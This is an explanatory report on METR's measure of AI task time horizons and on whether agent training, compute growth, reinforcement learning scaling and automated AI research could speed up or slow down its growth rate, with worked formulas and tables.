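# How agent training, compute scaling and automated AI research could change the growth rate of AI time horizons

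## What an AI time horizon is and what its growth rate means

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by the working time a skilled human needs for the same task. A system with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human an hour. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, introduced the measure in March 2025. METR found that the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, from early 2025, reached 110 minutes.

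Forecasters extend this line to estimate when AI systems will carry out projects that take people weeks or months. Any such estimate assumes a future growth rate, and the rate may change. Developers now train models to act as agents, which work through many steps using tools such as a command line. The supply of computing power may grow more slowly than it has. Algorithms keep improving, and AI systems have begun to help with AI research. Researchers disagree about how much each of these developments will matter, and sometimes about what kind of change it would bring.

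### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts from 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Examples include identifying which of four files is a shell script (three seconds), finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes), writing a script that converts data from one format to another with only examples to show the rules (56 minutes), and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster (eight hours). A program scores every task.

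The researchers timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of experience on average, on most of the tasks. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a one-hour success and a four-hour success give a length of two hours. This leaves out failed attempts, which made up almost half of the attempts on the longer tasks. The researchers acknowledge that the omission probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, and the models less capable. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves.

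Each model then attempts each task about eight times inside a scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, the researchers set the pass mark at human performance.

The next step is to fit a logistic curve for each model, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 to near 0 as tasks get longer. The curve relates success to the logarithm of task length, so the step from one minute to two counts as much as the step from one hour to two:

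probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and h and β are the two values fitted for the model. When t equals h, the formula gives a success probability of one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), which for 80% is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

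If a model has a 50% horizon, h, of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86, its 80% horizon is 12 minutes. The curve gives it an 88% chance of completing a six-minute task, 36% for a two-hour task and 23% for a four-hour task. This fivefold gap between the two horizons is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. They also found nearly the same doubling time for both, 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the curve has only two free values per model and so cannot fit its upper part separately from its middle.

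### Reading the number

A horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take humans, not how long an AI system can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where the organisation publishes new measurements, warns against confusing the two. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a human two hours may take an agent far less.

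A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average, and an agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human in the definition is closer to a new hire than to an experienced employee. Kwa and colleagues tested a few real repair jobs from METR's own code. One took the code's maintainer five minutes and an outside contractor 81 minutes. Across the jobs that both groups attempted, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and the models' success rates matched the contractors' times rather than the maintainers'.

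Estimates of a single model's time horizon are imprecise. METR (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The slope of the trend is more certain than any single estimate, because a task set that is too easy raises every model's horizon together. The tasks also cover a narrow sample of work and are nearly too easy to measure the best models. According to METR's tracker, values above 16 hours are unreliable on the suite it used until the autumn of 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents an update that adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

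### Growth rate and doubling time

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that the horizon grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor over any two periods of equal length. If the horizon today is H and the doubling time is d, the horizon after a time T is H × 2^(T/d).

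The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported 212 days. Both are about seven months, which means the time horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. The growth rate is the number of doublings per year, here about 1.7, so halving the doubling time doubles the growth rate. Growth since 2024 looks faster, with a doubling time of 89 days on the enlarged task set that METR (2026) adopted in January.

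Doubling the time a task takes humans does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises close to linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Horizons could grow faster while models cross this flat stretch, even if their underlying ability improved at a constant pace. A change in the growth rate of horizons is therefore some evidence of a change in the speed of AI progress, but either can change without the other.

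### Why the rate matters more than the level

If METR had overstated every horizon tenfold, the true trend would lag the published one by 3.3 doublings, because ten is 2 to the power of 3.3. At seven months per doubling, every forecast date would be about 23 months later, whether the forecast was for one-day tasks or one-year tasks.

An error in the growth rate makes a forecast increasingly wrong over time, without limit. If a forecaster expects horizons to double every seven months but they double every three and a half, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 10 after 23 months, 100 after 46 months and 1,000 after 70 months.

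Kwa and colleagues calculate when AI would reach a one-month time horizon, starting from OpenAI's o1. Its horizon was 39 minutes, eight doublings short of a month of human work, or about 167 hours. At 218 days per doubling, close to the paper's main estimate, AI would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would be 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years. By the same arithmetic, doubling the growth rate would bring the date forward by 2.4 years, more than the delay from overestimating o1's horizon tenfold. The growth rates in actual use differ by nearly a factor of two. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* puts the one-month horizon at the end of 2029 with a seven-month doubling time and at the end of 2027 with a four-month one.

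### Level effects and rate effects

A level effect raises the trend line once without changing its slope, while a rate effect changes the slope. Suppose the best horizon is two hours and the doubling time is seven months. With a level effect, a new training method might immediately double the horizon to four hours, after which it would keep doubling every seven months. With a rate effect, the horizon would still start at two hours, but the doubling time would fall to three and a half months.

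| Months from the start | No change | Level effect: horizon doubles once | Rate effect: doubling time halves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours |
| 7 | 4 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 14 | 8 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| 28 | 32 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours |

The level effect puts horizons seven months ahead of the old trend, and that lead is still seven months at the end of the table. By then, the rate effect has put horizons 28 months ahead, and its lead is still growing.

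A one-time gain is hard to distinguish from a rate effect because real gains arrive gradually. Suppose the one-time doubling spreads evenly over the first seven months as developers learn to use the new method. The horizon then climbs from two hours to eight along the same path as under the rate effect, so no measurement of horizons in those months could distinguish them. The paths diverge only afterwards, when growth returns to its old rate if the gain was one-time. A period of fast growth is therefore poor evidence about future growth unless something is known about its cause.

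The growth rate can also keep rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. This is called superexponential growth. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months in total. Kwa and colleagues argue that something like this has to happen if anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that completes every task that human experts can, at or above the chosen success rate. No task would be too long for such a system, so its horizon would be infinite, and steady exponential growth never reaches infinity. The argument doesn't establish when growth would start to speed up, and METR's note on limitations says there is little data on how sharply it would do so.

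### What goes into AI progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. Experiment compute is the computing power that a developer uses for research trials, such as small training runs that test an idea before the developer uses it in a large model.

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, is a small-scale example. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, in 82 steps and on standardised hardware. Growth in effective compute is the growth in training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a developer uses four times as much training compute, and better algorithms need a third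 as much for the same result, effective compute grows twelvefold.

Research labour is the work of finding such improvements. METR interviewed two of the contest's most active participants and estimated that each 1% gain in speed took roughly 16 hours of work, a figure it calls very uncertain. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed. Testing an idea uses experiment compute whether or not the idea works, so extra researchers, human or AI, may not help much if they have to wait for chips.

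After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error. The model attempts tasks, a checker scores the results, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Agent training applies this mostly to tasks that take many steps and use tools. It works best where a program can check the answer. METR's original tasks all have that property, so horizons on them may grow faster than on work that is harder to score.

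These inputs can produce either kind of effect. Suppose every tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. The doubling time then stays constant only while effective compute grows by a constant factor every year. Under this assumption, a lasting slowdown in compute growth is a rate effect, and a single large purchase of chips is a level effect.

### The three forces in METR's paper

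Kwa and colleagues name three forces that could change the slope. All three verdicts are judgements, and the paper attaches no numbers to them.

Agency training, the paper's term for agent training, might explain why horizons seem to have grown faster since 2024. It could keep growth above the old trend, because it may use compute more efficiently than pretraining does as tasks get longer. Or it could be a level effect, a one-time boost from easy early gains. The paper concludes that agency training is more likely to raise the growth rate than to lower it, compared with the 2019 to 2024 trend.

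Kwa and colleagues note that the training compute of the most impressive language models has grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2. It is unclear whether developers can increase compute by many more factors of ten within five years, either for training or for running the models. Kwa and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but they expect more investment in algorithms to offset part of the slowdown.

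AI research depends mainly on compute and researcher time, so AI systems that replace some of the researchers' work, or make training more efficient, would speed up progress. According to the paper, substantial automation is likely once horizons reach tens of hours, and is expected to shorten the remaining time to a one-month horizon. METR has since looked for this effect at Anthropic. In November 2026, it estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

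## The case that training models to act as agents speeds up growth

Kwa and colleagues expect agent training to raise the growth rate of time horizons. To do so, it has to reduce the errors that end long tasks, and keep reducing them faster than earlier methods did. There is good evidence that errors have become rarer, some evidence that agent training helped, and much weaker evidence that improvement will continue at a faster pace.

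### How agent training works

Pretraining adjusts a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next in a text. These adjustments don't depend on whether anyone completed a task.

In agent training, the task might be to repair a program that fails its tests. The model writes a command, a computer runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. When the attempt ends, the checker runs the tests again. The model makes several attempts at the same task.

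A common method gives every action in an attempt the same credit, which is the attempt's score minus the group's average. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25, so the actions in the successful attempt get a credit of +0.75 and become more likely, while those in the failed attempts get −0.25 and become less likely. A blunder in a successful attempt also becomes more likely, and averaging this out takes many attempts. If all four attempts fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

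Unlike text prediction, agent training needs no record of how a person did the work, only a task and a checker. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this allows training on much longer tasks, for which human supervision would cost too much. Agent training also helps prepare the model for long tasks by making it continue from its own earlier actions, including its mistakes. In pretraining it only continues existing text, so it gets no practice at recovering from errors it has just made.

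### Why small gains per step matter

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of success is p^n, and the 50% horizon, counted in steps, is

horizon = ln 0.5 / ln p

Halving the error rate per step doubles the horizon, from 69 steps at 99% accuracy to 138 steps at 99.5%. At 99.9% accuracy, the horizon is 693 steps.

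Sinha and colleagues use this formula to explain how horizons can grow exponentially while scores on short tasks hardly move. Going from 99% to 99.5% doubles the horizon, and the next doubling adds only a quarter of a percentage point to the score, so progress would seem to slow to someone who looks only at short tasks.

The formula also shows how far the error rate must fall for agent training to have a rate effect. If an agent starts with an error rate of 1% per step and its horizon doubles every seven months, the error rate must fall to 0.09% within two years. If the horizon doubles every three and a half months, the error rate must fall to 0.009% in the same period. Now suppose agent training cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.25% and then yields no further gains. The horizon rises from 69 steps to 277, which is two doublings, or 14 months of progress at the old pace. Compounding over many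 steps turns a small gain in accuracy into a much longer horizon, but growth then returns to its old rate.

Sinha and colleagues assume for this calculation that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects itself. If the agent can correct itself, its horizon can be much longer. An agent that errs on 1% of its steps but repairs half of those errors has the same horizon as one that errs on 0.5% and repairs none. If the first agent repairs 90% of its errors, its horizon is 693 steps, ten times as long as without repair.

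### The half-life model and its revision

Steps are hard to count in real tasks. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, works with human working time instead. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a human. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. With a constant hazard, success declines with task length the way a radioactive sample decays, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life:

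probability of success = (1/2)^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes a quarter of two-day tasks, because it has to get through both days. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

Ord judged that this curve fits METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one free parameter per AI model instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part means failing the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. Under this curve, the hazard rate halves every seven months if the time horizon doubles every seven months.

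Humans did not fit the constant-hazard curve. In METR's data, they succeed about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours, or eight half-lives, would be 0.4%. (Ord's text gives 6.25%, but his formula gives 0.4%.) Ord suggests that humans may be better at repairing the parts of a task that went wrong, or that theDATA may reflect a mix of people of different ability. Even if each person had a constant hazard, the group's average success rate would fall more slowly than a constant hazard predicts.

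In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard for AI agents as well. A new analysis of METR's data had persuaded him. It used a Weibull curve, which has an extra value, k, for how the hazard changes during a task. In terms of the 50% horizon, the curve is

probability of success = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

With k at 1, this is the half-life model. With k below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. The estimates for AI models were all below 1 and mostly near 0.6, while the estimate for humans was about 0.37. The formula gives these success rates for agents and humans with the same 50% horizon:

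| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

METR's finding that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons already suggested that the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. A constant hazard would make them 3.1 times shorter, and a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 would make them 6.6 times shorter. Success rates on very short and very long tasks remain uncertain. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, according to Ord, but its 99% horizon is 20 times as long as the Weibull curve's.

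As models improved, k hardly changed. Horizons grew because the hazard shrank by the same factor at every point in the task. If agent training had taught models to handle long tasks the way humans do, k should have moved towards the human value of 0.37. Better error repair may still explain part of the progress, since an agent that repairs a fixed share of its errors at every stage also has a lower hazard throughout.

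A k below 1 doesn't show that agents learn as they go, either, because averaging over easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. In the discussion below *a slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, its author suggests that a fixed hurdle at the start, such as understanding the instructions, does too.

### What training could improve

Agent training could lower the hazard by making errors rarer at each step, improving the model's tool use, or teaching it to notice and fix mistakes. It could also help a model keep track of a task that is too long for its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

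METR found some of these changes in its early records. Kwa and colleagues had contractors read the transcripts of tasks on which newer models did much better than older ones. The contractors found better tool use, better reasoning and code, and a greater tendency to change approach after a mistake. The researchers also sorted failed attempts by cause. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1. Failures from giving up too early rose from 8 to 16, perhaps because the tasks o1 failed were harder.

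OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length, but it was still a weak agent. Kwa and colleagues had to give it a modified scaffold because it seemed to struggle with tools and feedback from its environment. The comparison is therefore better evidence about reasoning than about practice with tools, and the two models differ in other ways too.

Sinha and colleagues tested persistence separately, with a repetitive task designed to need no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that gave every word in a list a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models did the first turn almost perfectly, but the accuracy of the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

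Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes, which made further mistakes more likely. To show this, the researchers replaced the earlier turns of the conversation with invented ones that contained a chosen share of wrong answers. Models did worse at turn 100 when that share was higher. Larger models were less affected by the length of the conversation but not by the errors in it, which lowered the performance of even models with more than 200 billion parameters. A model that predicts text could be expected to behave this way, because the most likely continuation of a text full of errors contains more errors.

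The thinking versions of Qwen3, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Qwen's developers had trained them with reinforcement learning, which may have shifted them from continuing the text towards getting the answer right. But the thinking versions also work without their reasoning from earlier turns, and errors reduced the accuracy of ordinary models less when the researchers removed the history. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

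In another test, the models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed beyond a handful of steps, while its thinking version R1 managed more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy, against 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sinha and colleagues consider success on such tasks necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. Real tasks offer many possible actions and often several workable plans, and their steps vary in difficulty.

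### From fewer errors to faster growth

Everything so far is compatible with a one-time gain. The argument for a lasting rise in the growth rate starts from Kwa and colleagues' suggestion that agent training may use compute more efficiently than pretraining. The dictionary experiment gives this some support, because a different kind of training apparently stopped errors from causing more errors, and making models larger did not. Neither Kwa and colleagues nor Sinha and colleagues tested the suggestion directly by measuring the horizon gained per unit of compute from agent training and from pretraining.

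The LessWrong essay helps show when a cheaper method would change the growth rate. It treats the hazard rate as the share of subtasks that an agent has not yet mastered, and assumes that this share falls as a power of the amount of relevant training data, D. The horizon is then proportional to D^a, where a is a constant. If a is 0.5, the horizon doubles once a year when D grows fourfold a year, and about 1.7 times a year when D grows tenfold a year.

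On this model, agent training has a rate effect if it makes useful data grow faster or if it raises a. If it only makes each example twice as useful, that is equivalent to doubling D once, which is a level effect. Data could plausibly grow faster in programming and mathematics, where a computer can generate and check any number of exercises. However, the essay's author expects limits on compute to slow this growth soon, and expects little of what models learn from these exercises to carry over to work such as medical research or controlling robots.

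Agent training also has a feedback loop that pretraining lacks. A model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails, so a better agent can learn from tasks its predecessor could not. *A slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing* makes a similar point about pretraining in its discussion: a more capable starting model succeeds more often and so wastes fewer attempts.

The half-life model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose developers run eight attempts at a task ten times as long as the agent's horizon. Each attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.8%. Once the horizon has doubled, the same task is only five times as long as the horizon. Each attempt then has a 1 in 32 chance, and the chance of at least one success rises to 22%. Practice on medium-length tasks would therefore make long tasks usable for training,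 and practice on those would lengthen the horizon again.

With a k of 0.6, the chance of at least one success rises from 41% to 76% instead. The agent can then learn from long tasks from the start, so a longer horizon makes fewer new tasks usable for training. In either case, the feedback may sustain growth without speeding it up. If each doubling of the horizon makes the next range of tasks usable, and each range takes equally long to master, the doubling time stays constant. Growth becomes superexponential only if each range takes less time to master than the one before.

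### Experiments with long tasks

Researchers who train agents on long tasks already plan around this feedback. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes training an agent that answers research questions by searching text and images. The agent starts with a small budget of tool calls, which grows to 75 turns as the agent becomes able to use them. Early in training, extra turns mostly prolonged attempts that had already gone wrong.

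An agent that learns from a single score at the end of a long attempt gets little information about which actions mattered. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) addresses this problem by taking a successful attempt and first starting the agent near the end of it. The starting point then moves backwards, so the goal is always a manageable distance away.

The clearest figures come from Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *KLong*, who trained a model with 106 billion parameters to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours. The researchers first had the model imitate thousands of attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Whole attempts did not fit into the context window, so they cut each one into overlapping pieces and put the task and the paper at the start of every piece. Then came reinforcement learning with a time limit of two hours, later four and finally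 six. The scores are from PaperBench, a benchmark of 20 papers:

| Stage of training | PaperBench score |
| --- | --- |
| General training only | 38.6 |
| After imitating long attempts | 55.9 |
| After reinforcement learning with a 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
| With a 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| With a 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

Imitation contributed 17.3 of the 24 points. It also trained the model to work for longer, with the average attempt growing from 115 turns to 733 and from 1.5 hours to almost nine. But imitation helps weaker models catch up, and the developers of the strongest model have no stronger model to imitate. The 6.7 points from reinforcement learning therefore matter more for growth in the longest time horizon.

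The 6.7-point gain carried over only weakly to other tasks. The model went from 304 to 314 solved problems out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and from 15 to 23 out of 300 on a set of security tasks. It also went from 7 to 8 out of 48 on a set of hard command-line tasks, but one extra success could easily be chance.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of work, training teams of up to nine copies of one model in 147 environments. The time limit rose during training until some episodes lasted more than five hours. Every action by every copy received the same credit, based on the team's total reward. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

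It is somewhat surprising that such crude sharing of credit works over five hours and nine agents. This suggests that training on long tasks can make progress before anyone has worked out how to tell which action deserves the credit. However, the gain of 5.5 points is modest, and the team did no better than a single agent on the coding benchmarks, which are the closest to METR's tasks.

### What would make the gains last

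These experiments show that training on long tasks helps, but not how much it adds to the growth rate, because benchmark points do not convert into doublings of the time horizon. The faster trend since 2024 does not show how much it adds either, because a one-time gain spread over two years would look the same as a lasting increase in the growth rate.

For the effect to last, developers have to keep finding longer tasks with reliable checkers, and agents have to keep learning from them as quickly as before. That gets harder as tasks lengthen, because if an attempt takes twice as long, the same computers complete half as many attempts in a day. Liu and colleagues found reinforcement learning on complete 12-hour attempts infeasible, so they imposed time limits.

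In KLong, three stages of reinforcement learning, each with a longer time limit, added 1.4, 1.4 and 3.9 points. If agent training were running out of easy gains, each extension should add less than the one before, and there is no sign of that up to six hours. But each stage also added more training, so the longer limit may not be what raised the score.

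## The case that agent training gives a one-time gain

Reinforcement learning used so little compute at first that developers could multiply it many times while barely raising the total cost of training. They can't keep doing that once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of that cost. When the scale-up ends, time horizons may be well above the old trend but growing at close to the old rate.

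### The catch-up argument

Take some invented figures. Reinforcement learning makes up 1% of a developer's training compute and grows tenfold a year, while the total grows fourfold. Its share then grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, and it would take up the whole total after

ln 100 / ln 2.5 = 5.0 years

Growth has to slow somewhat earlier, because pretraining needs compute too. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total.

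Compute for reinforcement learning at first grew much faster than in this example. OpenAI said that it had trained its reasoning model o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, which came out four months earlier. In the 2025 essay *How far can reasoning models scale*, the AI research organisation Epoch AI thinks this almost certainly refers to reinforcement learning alone. Tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year, and at that pace reinforcement learning would grow from 1% of training compute to all of it in ten months. Epoch AI expected reinforcement learning to catch up with total training compute by about 2026, after which progress in reasoning models might slow.

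The starting share is uncertain. Epoch AI puts reinforcement learning at about 20% of the cost of pretraining for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model about as good as o1. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.75% for its sister model, R1-Zero. The difference hardly affects the date, because with thousandfold growth a year, reinforcement learning would catch up with pretraining in three and a half months from a 20% share and in seven months from 3.75%.

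### What a one-time gain does to forecasts

If agent training makes time horizons eight times as long and then adds nothing more, the one-time gain is three doublings. If horizons otherwise keep doubling every seven months, as they did before, they will reach every later milestone 21 months earlier.

The larger danger for a forecaster is to mistake the gain for a new growth rate. Suppose the horizon starts at 15 minutes and the eightfold gain arrives evenly over 21 months. The old trend supplies three doublings in that time and agent training another three, so the horizon reaches 16 hours and seems to double every three and a half months. The time left until later milestones then depends on what happens next:

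| Milestone | Doubling time stays at 3.5 months | Doubling time returns to 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One month of human work (167 hours) | 12 months | 24 months |
| One year of human work (2,000 hours) | 24 months | 49 months |
| Ten years of human work | 36 months | 72 months |

Both doubling times are close to ones that METR has measured.

### How much more reinforcement learning buys

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, or hours of work by a single AI chip, to study how performance improves with reinforcement learning. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Its success rate on problems held back from training followed an S-shaped curve:

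gain so far = total possible gain / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model has made 50% of the gain at M, 91% at ten times M and 99% at a hundred times M, so the first tenfold increase past M adds 41% of the gain and the second adds 8%. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

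Using higher numerical precision in the last step of the model's calculations raised the ceiling on this curve from 52% to 61%. Longer answers also raised it, although progress was slower at first. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the small one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect of model size on travel-planning tasks. With one way of scoring attempts, going from 3 to 7 billion parameters raised the success rate by 15.8 percentage points. But larger models only partly solve the problem, because training them uses the same total compute. According to *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), larger models learn more efficiently, but each further increase in size helps less.

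A success rate can't exceed 100%, so its curve must flatten even if the model could go on to learn longer tasks. The Interconnects newsletter article *How to scale RL* (2025) treats the curves as a tool for choosing between training methods, and points out that the study by Khatri and colleagues did not cover different training data or very long tasks. Khatri and colleagues leave agent training to future work.

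In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimated the returns to reinforcement learning from OpenAI's published charts of its models' scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. o1's score rose from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning, and from about 20% to 80% when the model could write about 100 times as much before answering. Ord calculates that, at the slope of the reinforcement learning chart, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training.

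He then compares this with pretraining. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each model used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. By earlier estimates, each of those increases had the same effect as a thousandfold increase in the compute used to answer a question. For the same gain, reinforcement learning compute would have to grow by twice as many factors of ten, or a millionfold.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was worthwhile despite these poor returns while it used little compute compared with pretraining. Going from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase raises the total 5.5-fold. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggests that its model Grok 4 had reached that point. In October 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far off, with perhaps one more tenfold increase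 available for relatively little extra compute. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has since used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 than went into pretraining the underlying model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a second-hand account on an agency's blog.

Ord's figures allow a rough estimate of how much growth would slow. Pretraining adds 0.3 GPT-sized steps a year when its compute grows fourfold a year. Reinforcement learning adds another 0.5 steps a year while its compute grows a thousandfold a year, but only 0.1 once that growth slows to fourfold. If the two contributions simply add up, progress is 2.7 times as fast as with pretraining alone during the catch-up, and 1.3 times as fast afterwards.

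Growth in horizons would then slow sharply, but not all the way to the old rate. If compute accounted for all of the growth, the doubling time would be a little over five months, instead of the old seven. If compute accounted for only part of it, the doubling time would be closer to seven.

The evidence for these returns is limited, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out. OpenAI left the compute figures off the o1 charts, and a mathematics competition may be a poor guide to long tasks. Extending a straight line over six orders of magnitude is also risky. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tested this kind of extrapolation in Craftax, a survival game. The fitted laws predicted results accurately for 10 to 100 times as much compute, but the best performance at each level of compute did not follow a single straight line on logarithmic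 axes.

### New environments instead of more attempts

Khatri and colleagues increased compute by training repeatedly on the same problems, which may be the least productive way to increase it. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and separately varied the number of environments (the software in which an agent acts), the number of tasks, and the number of attempts per task.

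They measured error as the negative logarithm of the success rate. The part of the error that each input can reduce shrank as a power of that input. For the 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, the exponents imply these gains:

| Input that grows tenfold | Exponent | Reduction in that part of the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environments | 0.41 | 61% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 45% |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 22% |

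Two runs with the same compute differed by 14 percentage points in success rate because they divided their data differently. When there were few environments, adding tasks barely raised the success rate.

Reinforcement learning may therefore have more room to improve than the curves of Khatri and colleagues suggest, if developers keep adding new environments. However, He and colleagues claim only that the ranking of the exponents holds generally. The exact values may differ for the best models, which are far larger than the ones they studied.

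### Why long tasks give little feedback

Pretraining gives a model feedback on every token, whereas an agent may get a single score for an attempt of many thousands of tokens. If the score records only success or failure, it provides one bit of information when the two are equally likely and less on average otherwise. For an agent that succeeds 2% of the time, the average is 0.14 bits. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

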